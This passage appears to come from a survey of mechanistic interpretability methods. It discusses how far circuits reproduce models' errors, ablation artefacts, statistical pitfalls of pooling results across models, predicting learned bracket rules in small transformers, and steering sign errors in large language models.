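If a circuit misses errors because it lacks some components, adding those components should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the hand-built circuit, each one an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. They looked for the set with the highest value of

error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 points) − *λ* × (number of outputs added)

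where *λ* sets the penalty for size. They ended up with 63 additions and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. In absolute numbers, the larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 correct answers.

The enlarged circuit is also more than three times the size of the original, which had 26 heads at fixed positions, and a circuit that includes more of the model should behave more like it. But random additions with the same structure reached only 17% to 41%, with a median of 29%. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

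A more informative control tests whether the original circuit's margin differs from the model's only by a constant. If the omitted components lowered the right name's logit by exactly 2 on every prompt, the circuit's margin would correlate perfectly with the model's, but the circuit would miss every error where the model's margin was between −2 and 0. A constant shift towards the repeated name would fix this completely. Zhang and colleagues tried such a shift, choosing its size so that correct agreement matched that of the larger circuit, and error agreement reached only 20.4%. What the original circuit lacks must therefore vary from prompt to prompt.

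The researchers then traced how the added heads changed the answer on the 137 recovered errors. For example, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The added heads bring in information from the rest of the sentence, including the object, "bone", and this alters the signal that normally steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name. The Name Movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Copying only the altered signal into the original circuit made it give the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

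To test the role of the object, they replaced what the added heads read from it with what the same heads read when the object was "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the steering signal at its earlier value, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the answer largely, but not only, through that signal.

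Two other studies suggest that the object named in the prompt matters. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model. For name copying, many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small failed 42 of 45 prompts about "the keys" but only 19 of 255 about other objects. They counted any first word except the right name as a failure, so some of those failures may not be wrong names. Still, the hand-built circuit has no heads acting at the object's position, and researchers had treated the choice of object as unimportant.

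The other change that Zhang and colleagues traced begins in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the correct name at that name's position. This changes the keys that later heads use to find the name. The Name Movers then attend less to the correct name, and one of the Negative Name Movers attends to it more. Copying the changed keys at that position into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, either change alone was enough to reproduce at least 18 of the errors.

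This makes it harder to decide whether a mechanism was too weak or a competitor outweighed it. On these errors the Name Movers probably attended less to the right name than usual, so a per-example correlation on their attention could well suggest a weak mechanism. But the same heads produce the right answer once averages replace the rest of the model. Their weakness therefore begins outside the circuit, and the correlation would not reveal its source. The tracing also covers only the errors that the additions recovered, which leaves out the 56 of 225 that the larger circuit still misses.

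### Faulty components that outweigh sound ones

Circuit searches often use only prompts the model answers correctly. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) did this for their baseline circuits to reduce noise. For their main method, they instead examined every component that writes directly to the output, including those that promote wrong answers.

They tested seven models on a simple coding task, closing brackets. After "print(str(str(819", for example, a model has to close three. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so there are four candidate answers. With one or two brackets to close, every model was right at least 99% of the time.

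| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% |

The researchers converted each component's output into logits and checked whether the right token scored highest among the four. They called a component sound if it was right at least 70% of the time for more than one bracket count. Few components qualified. In CodeLlama, 27 attention heads reached 70% for one bracket count, six for two, and one for all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%.

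A head has to meet the standard for more than one number of brackets, because a head that always promotes four brackets will be right whenever the answer is four. GPT-2 XL has more than a dozen heads that meet the standard for four brackets, but only one of them also meets it for any other number. The evidence that a model computed the right answer but did not output it is therefore much stronger for CodeLlama than for GPT-2 XL.

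Rai and colleagues also measured how selective the components are. They counted a token as promoted if its logit was at least half of the component's highest. A few components promoted the right token on most of the prompts that called for it, but none promoted a token only when it was right. One neuron in CodeLlama raises the logits of the tokens for three and four brackets together. The right answer therefore depends on the sum of many unselective contributions, and on this account the model fails when the unreliable components dominate that sum.

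To repair the errors, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy with three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads did the same for every other model except GPT-2 small, which still failed with four brackets. The researchers could not explain this exception, because the repair worked in GPT-2 medium, which has just as few accurate heads for four brackets. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. With 20 heads strengthened, scores on a general programming benchmark changed by less than a percentage point in CodeLlama and Pythia, and rose from 11.6% to 17.1% in Llama-2.

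The repair is consistent with interference but doesn't establish it, because strengthening sound heads beyond their usual level would also correct errors that had another cause. Suppressing the faulty components would be a more direct test, but the study only strengthened the sound ones. The prompts also differ in little except a three-digit number, and many of the accuracies are 0% or 100%, so those cases have no mix of successes and errors to compare. CodeLlama and Pythia with four brackets are the obvious cases to test. If interference explains their errors, the faulty components should favor the wrong answer more strongly on the 13% or 17% of prompts that these models get wrong than on the rest.

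### When ablation changes how the circuit behaves

The heads in a circuit normally receive input from the whole model. Ablation replaces part of that input, so the circuit may behave in ways it never does in the intact model, and it may fail to reproduce an error for that reason alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that apparently minor details of the ablation change a circuit's score considerably. Error agreement also varies with the choice of replacement values. For the hand-built name-copying circuit, it was 15.2% with averages, 40.6% with values from another prompt, and 10.0% with constants trained to keep the output close to the model's.

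The worst-case study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso contains a clear example of the problem. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 donor prompts, and replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the donor. For each of the million pairs, they computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The average for name copying was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same donor prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit tended to answer "file", although the word did not appear in the prompt it was supposed to complete. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took this as a sign that important components lie outside the circuit, which may be true, but the wrong answer itself came from the donor prompt.

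A third circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, matched the model much more closely. Its first choice was the same as the model's even on the ten worst pairs.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this problem context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Geng and Zhang also led the study of error agreement. They and their colleagues tested whether the distortion leads researchers to prefer the wrong circuit. For four language tasks, they compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. They used one set of prompts to score each circuit's faithfulness, based on KL divergence, and another to measure how often the circuit gave the model's own answer or, in the task about years, a correct one. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the score favoured the circuit that did worse on the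 second set in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of about one to two percentage points. With zeros as replacements, the worse circuit got the better score in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average loss was nearly 12 points.

To test whether distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs, including some from small models with known mechanisms, in which the score still favoured the worse circuit on new prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the signals outside them to their normal values. The score then favoured the better circuit in 96 of the pairs, and in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 random selections per pair, so chance may have contributed, although each success also had to hold on separate prompts. Geng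 and colleagues point out that the restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself.

None of this shows that distortion explains low error agreement. Each task had only 100 test prompts. GPT-2 small would get about one of them wrong on name copying, so the agreement Geng and colleagues measured on that task is almost entirely agreement on correct answers.

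The 63 added heads provide more relevant evidence, but restoring their outputs might either complete the mechanism or only return the original heads to their normal working conditions. The first explanation seems better for errors that depend on the object, because substituting "snack" changed only what the added heads had read from the object, and that was enough to change the answer. Those heads therefore carry specific information that helps determine which name the model predicts.

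### What error agreement adds to a correlation

Error agreement doesn't require the researcher to choose a component to measure, and it tests whether the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the model. In the documentation task, for example, a weak signal for the right argument might predict that the model will fail, but not which of the 13 wrong arguments it will name.

A per-example correlation is measured in the intact model, so it is free of context distortion. Correlation and running the circuit alone fail in different ways, so it is worth using both. If an internal measure is low on examples the model gets wrong, but the circuit alone answers them correctly, the next step is to look for inputs from outside the circuit that weaken the mechanism. If the measure is normal on those examples and the circuit alone answers them correctly, a competing mechanism outside the circuit becomes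 more likely.

Both need many errors. With 225 errors, an error agreement of 75% has a 95% interval of about ±6 points. Zhang and colleagues left out two benchmark tasks on which the models made only seven and five errors.

They describe error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test. If the ablation is fair, a circuit that answers correctly on examples the model gets wrong cannot fully explain those errors.

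Reproducing the model's wrong answers is not sufficient, because a different computation can produce the same ones. In one benchmark setting with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bias to each answer letter. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%, even though no more of the model had been added to the circuit.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a match on a single prompt reveals very little, since two very different functions can give the same output on one input. Adding a component that belongs in the circuit can even break the match on that prompt while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall. Agreement on hundreds of varied errors is less likely to be a coincidence, but it still shows only that the answers match. A stronger test would use the traced path to predict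 new errors, for example by specifying in advance which objects should make GPT-2 small choose the repeated name.

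## Comparing models with one another

Evidence about why GPT-2 small names the wrong person may not apply to a model with a different architecture or training data. Researchers therefore often repeat the per-example check on several models to see whether an explanation holds beyond one, as de Varda and colleagues did with 13 models and Gong did with 15. Using several models also adds another source of variation, because models differ in how often they fail as well as in which examples they fail on.

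### Which examples fail and which models fail

A measure can predict which models fail more often without predicting which examples any of them gets wrong. Suppose longer training makes a model attend more strongly to the right name and also improves many other parts of the model. Average attention to that name would then be higher in the more accurate models, even if no model attended less to it in the sentences it got wrong. Attention could also predict each model's errors well while its average was the same in every model, in which case it couldn't explain why some models fail more than others.

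The claim that a mechanism explains a model's failures is about individual examples within one model. Comparing models tests a different claim, for example, that models trained in a certain way fail more because they lack the mechanism.

Pooling examples from different models can produce a large correlation between an internal measure and correctness, even if the measure doesn't explain any one model's failures. Suppose one model gets 90% of the examples right and always puts an attention weight of 0.8 on the correct name, while another gets 30% right and always puts 0.4 there. Attention correlates with correctness across the pooled examples, but it never varies within either model, so it can't help explain which examples either one gets wrong.

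Now pool equal numbers of examples from the two models. The first model supplies three quarters of the correct answers, so their average attention is 0.70. It supplies only one eighth of the errors, so their average is 0.45. Attention has a standard deviation of 0.20 over the pooled examples, and 60% of the answers are correct, so

*r* = ((0.70 − 0.45) / 0.20) × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.61

With 1,000 examples from each model, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.58 to 0.64. The interval is narrow because the formula assumes 2,000 independent examples, but the data contain only two values of attention, one for each model. The correlation between any two models that differ in both attention and accuracy would be 1 or −1.

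For groups of equal size, the pooled covariance splits into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within models + covariance of the models' averages

In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.06. A researcher can remove the second part by subtracting each model's averages from its attention weights and correctness scores before pooling. Reporting a separate correlation for each model is simpler and usually more informative.

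Pooling results from several models can also reverse a relation that holds within each one. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, trained three models to recognise names in one African language and tested them in another. Their internal measure was how much more similar a model's representations were for a sentence and its translation than for unrelated sentences. Within each model, language pairs with a higher value tended to give better results, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.60. Over all 396 combinations of model and language pair, the correlation was −0.18. AfriBERTa had the highest average on the measure but the lowest average performance, and this difference between models outweighed the relation within them.

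Pooling other groups, such as languages, causes the same problems. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) reports both kinds of mistake in one analysis of several African languages. Controlling for language reduced one internal statistic's correlation with the outcome measure from 0.296 to 0.061 and changed another's from −0.009 to −0.127. Screening measures by their pooled correlations would have kept the first and discarded the second. When Lu and colleagues pooled languages in their study of interference between concepts, clear negative correlations within languages almost disappeared, because the languages differed in how hard they were for the model.

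### How many independent models there are

Testing a general claim, such as that language models fail when a certain mechanism is weak, requires a sample of models. Thousands of examples can give a precise correlation for each model, but they don't increase the number of models. A correlation of 0.60 across 13 models has an approximate 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.87. With five models, the interval for the same correlation is −0.60 to 0.97.

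Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, and models from the same family share much of their design and training data. A standard formula shows how much this can matter when a researcher averages a result over families of equal size:

effective number of models = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same family. Fifteen models in three families of five, with *ρ* = 0.8, provide about as much information as 3.6 independent models.

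Models from different families may not be independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, while choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 13%. Among 71 models on another, the average was 60%, while random choice would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture raised agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more even after the researchers controlled for both.

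Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would lead unrelated models to the same answer too. But a model's name doesn't always show what it has in common with others. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses models' outputs to estimate how closely they are related, and could predict about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores from that relatedness alone. A correlation between an internal measure and accuracy across models may therefore reflect shared ancestry.

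In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random starting points per size. During training, this attention grew along nearly the same curve in models of the same size (average correlation 0.99), and the curves were only slightly less alike across sizes (0.95). The heads emerged at similar times, but their positions in the network varied.

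Because of this variation, a researcher testing a mechanism in a second model can't just measure the head with the same number, but has to find the heads that do the same job. Even then, a weight of 0.4 in a model with several such heads may carry as much information as 0.8 in a model with one. Barez and colleagues use the term "weak universality" for models that converge on similar algorithms but represent them differently. If only weak universality holds, an explanation may apply to another model even though the original measurements do not.

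Comparisons between models also tend to leave out the most accurate models, which make too few errors to analyse. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested whether the margin from a circuit alone could rank a model's errors, but did not score the name-copying task, where models got at most 2% of examples wrong. De Varda and colleagues excluded combinations with too few correct answers. The remaining models have middling accuracy, so the results may not apply to a model that rarely fails. Harder examples would produce more errors, but those errors might have different causes.

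### Bracket rules in 270 small transformers

Researchers who train their own models can avoid some of these problems. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training strings were consistent with two rules. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept "(())", but only the counting rule accepts "())(()", where the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to close.

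Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so a model could learn either rule and still do almost perfectly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 new strings that satisfied only the counting rule. A model that had learned the counting rule would accept all of these, and one that had learned the nesting rule would reject them. The models' answers clustered around the two rules, but 18 one-layer models formed a separate cluster because they judged the new strings by their first bracket.

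Li and colleagues scored the new strings by the nesting rule, though nothing in the training data made that rule the right one. A per-example correlation would help little here because the models made almost no errors on familiar strings, and a model that follows the counting rule gets every new string wrong. We need to explain why one model learned a different rule from another.

To predict the rule, the researchers looked at attention from the last token, where the model outputs its answer. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In "())(()", only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if every violation gets more attention than every other position, or if every violation gets less. The researchers looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both violations and other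 positions.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. The heads were present in 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

Depth affects both the heads and which rule a model learns, so the two can correlate across models without a direct link. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also affected which rule the models learned. The table compares predictions from the heads, from general statistics of attention (such as the largest weight), and from the training settings alone. The AUC measures how well these predictions separate nesting models from the other models, rather than correct answers from errors.

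| Predictor | AUC on randomly chosen unseen models | AUC on models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the last column, all the models in each test group have the same depth and weight decay. The training settings can therefore distinguish them only by the number of heads per layer, which made a fall to near chance almost inevitable. The AUC of 0.73 is the better evidence that the heads carry information beyond the settings. The general statistics predicted slightly better than the heads, so good prediction doesn't require the researchers' account of what the heads do.

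### A pattern that suppresses the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues next tested whether these attention patterns produce the nesting rule. They made every head in a model spread its attention evenly, which removes the patterns but leaves the rest of the network in place. The result depended on the type of head. Models with heads that always attend more to violations accepted more of the new strings after this change, so these heads seem to support the nesting rule.

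Other heads, which the study calls sign-matching, attend to violations if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to the positions that are not violations. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule. But when the researchers flattened these heads' attention, the models rejected more of the new strings, so the attention pattern had made the models follow the rule less, even though it predicted that they would follow it. Replacing attention with its average gave the same result, as did changing one head at a time.

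This result depends on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads. They found the suppression in heads that were sign-matching on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. The suppression therefore doesn't apply to every head that could have been used to predict the rule in advance.

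The effects of ablation on familiar strings would also have predicted behaviour on new strings poorly. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed many models' answers to new strings. The two effects correlated at 0.24 across models, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a mechanism.

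They found a less dramatic separation between prediction and cause in 79 models that turn statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model can move the main verb's "does" to the front, which is correct, or move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Both rules fit the training sentences. The models shared a design and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, so differences in training settings can't explain the result.

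Of the 79 models, 59 had an early head that attended to the main auxiliary. About 45 of those 59 preferred the correct rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without the head, as calculated from the published precision and recall. The head's presence is therefore a useful but modest predictor. Ablating the head changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences unchanged.

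### Prediction as a goal

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen inputs should be a goal of interpretability in its own right. Engineers know what conditions may cause an instrument to fail, and similar knowledge about a model could help people decide where to use it. An earlier workshop version by Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, challenged the view that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

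Li and colleagues' argument draws on other sciences. Geneticists learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and the response to painkillers, and their interventions can mislead them. Editing a gene can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, which leaves researchers with a disproportionate number of cells in which that protein is defective. Li and colleagues also side with instrumentalism, the philosophical view that science should be judged by its predictions and not by whether its concepts correspond to real objects. On this view, an attention pattern can be a trace of the algorithm a model has learned, even if the model doesn't use the pattern to carry it out.

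The causal objection is that such a trace is reliable only while the process linking it to the behaviour stays the same. Different training could produce the pattern without the rule. A trace can also lead to the wrong repair. For example, adding more sign-matching heads to strengthen the nesting rule might weaken it. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that features with a causal role predicted errors more reliably than ordinary probes did when the prompts changed, which is some reason to think that causal knowledge makes prediction more robust.

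Prediction seems enough for choosing between models that resemble those in the original sample, but explaining why a model learned the counting rule requires more. A researcher could change the training so that these attention patterns rarely form, then see whether fewer models learn nesting. That experiment would intervene on the difference between models, whereas ablating a trained model tests only what that model uses.

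### Sign errors in five models

The opposite approach is to study a few existing models closely. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied errors in which a language model wrote a wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculated correctly. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, 4×4 matrix determinants and integration by parts. Their 3,253 cases consisted of 1,528 errors and 1,725 correct solutions.

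The researchers kept the more accurate models in the comparison by giving them more problems from the same generator. Gemma-3-27B needed 4,050 determinants to yield enough errors, while Qwen-2.5-72B needed 675. This approach takes more computation but doesn't require harder problems.

For each case, the researchers replayed the model's solution up to the sign. They converted the residual stream at every layer into logits and recorded how far the logit for the sign the model wrote exceeded the logit for the other sign. Among errors with a clear preference at the end of the network, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. The lead peaked equally late for correct signs, except in Gemma's determinants, where it did so in only 36% of cases. The same few late layers contributed most to both correct and incorrect signs.

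The location of the decision therefore can't explain why a model gets one sign wrong and another right. The strength of a layer's contribution might still differ between errors and correct answers. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote a plus sign in a determinant, its layer 79 added an average of 2.99 logits to that sign when the sign was wrong and 3.38 when it was right. Correlating this contribution with correctness across individual cases in Llama would show whether it predicts errors.

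In some models, a late layer acts as what Agarwal and colleagues call an amplifier, which supports whichever sign the model already favours. Others have a stamp, a layer that pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes. Qwen has two layers that push towards minus even when it correctly writes plus, and another layer usually opposes them. The researchers conclude that Qwen makes errors when nothing opposes its preference for minus. If a stamp's strength were the same on every example, it would contribute to every wrong minus, but its strength would not correlate with correctness.

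The researchers then subtracted the direction associated with minus at these layers. On new cases, the same intervention at the same strength changed between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs, depending on the model and task. The highest rate was for Llama on integration by parts, where it changed 13 of 14. Using a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923. The table combines the new cases with those the researchers used to design the test.

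| Model | Minus signs changed in errors: determinants | Minus signs changed in errors: integrals | Minus signs changed in correct answers: determinants | Minus signs changed in correct answers: integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

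In most cases where the intervention changed wrong signs, it changed many right ones too. It removes minus signs, which helps only when the minus was wrong. Even in the error cases, some changes were harmful, including 9 of Llama's 42 changes on determinants. The high percentages therefore show that the direction controls the sign, but not that it separates errors from correct answers. Only Qwen's integrals show a clean separation, since the intervention changed 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and none of the 75 right ones.

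Phi is the clearest evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Its decisions were at least as concentrated in the late layers as those of the other models, but the intervention changed almost none of Phi's decisions. About 15 layers contribute to the sign in Phi, and its median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits. The researchers had predicted that the intervention would fail on Phi before they scored the new cases.

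One such model is enough to refute the general claim that finding where a decision is made tells a researcher how to change it, but five models are too few to establish what does predict success. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the intervention changes stamps more easily than amplifiers. Their results don't fit that pattern well, since Llama, which they describe as a pure amplifier, changed more often on both tasks than Qwen, the clearest stamp. Testing thousands of cases doesn't solve this problem, because each model is only one example of its kind of mechanism.

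### Predicting how well a model generalises

Some researchers use whole circuits to predict average performance instead of individual errors. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) asked whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. For each subtask, Sun ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by their estimated importance, then compared the rankings between subtasks.

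The subtasks fell into about five groups, with similar circuits within each group. For example, sums with the longer number first had different circuits from sums with the longer number second. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, although the order doesn't change the answer. Accuracy changed smoothly within the groups and often sharply between them.

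This comparison is between subtasks within one model, so it shows which kinds of sum are hard for Gemma but not why another model does better. How to interpret stability also depends on what the researcher expects. When Sun tested another model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions, adding brackets to expressions with only "not" changed the circuit and lowered accuracy by 40%. Brackets also changed the circuit for expressions with both "not" and "and", but accuracy stayed steady. Sun regards the second change as appropriate because brackets can alter the meaning of those expressions. That is reasonable, but a researcher should decide which circuits should match before looking at the accuracy.

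Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did compare models. They trained 48 image classifiers on some styles of picture, such as photographs and paintings, and tested them on a style that they had left out. For each class of object, they found a circuit in each training style and computed

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

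where both averages compare circuits from different styles. A high score means that a model recognises dogs, say, in much the same way in photographs and paintings, and uses a different circuit for horses. Across the 48 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style.

The 48 models combine four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation, and they cluster by objective. Models trained with the standard objective had low scores and low accuracy, while those trained with an objective designed to find features that hold across styles had high scores and high accuracy. This grouping can't explain the whole correlation, which was still between 0.89 and 0.96 when the researchers compared architectures under the same objective. But each combination of architecture and objective has only three models, too few to test whether the score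 predicts accuracy when both are fixed.

Banerjee and colleagues recommend using the score alongside ordinary testing to choose between models. They caution that a high score is evidence that a model's circuits are stable, not that any individual prediction is correct.
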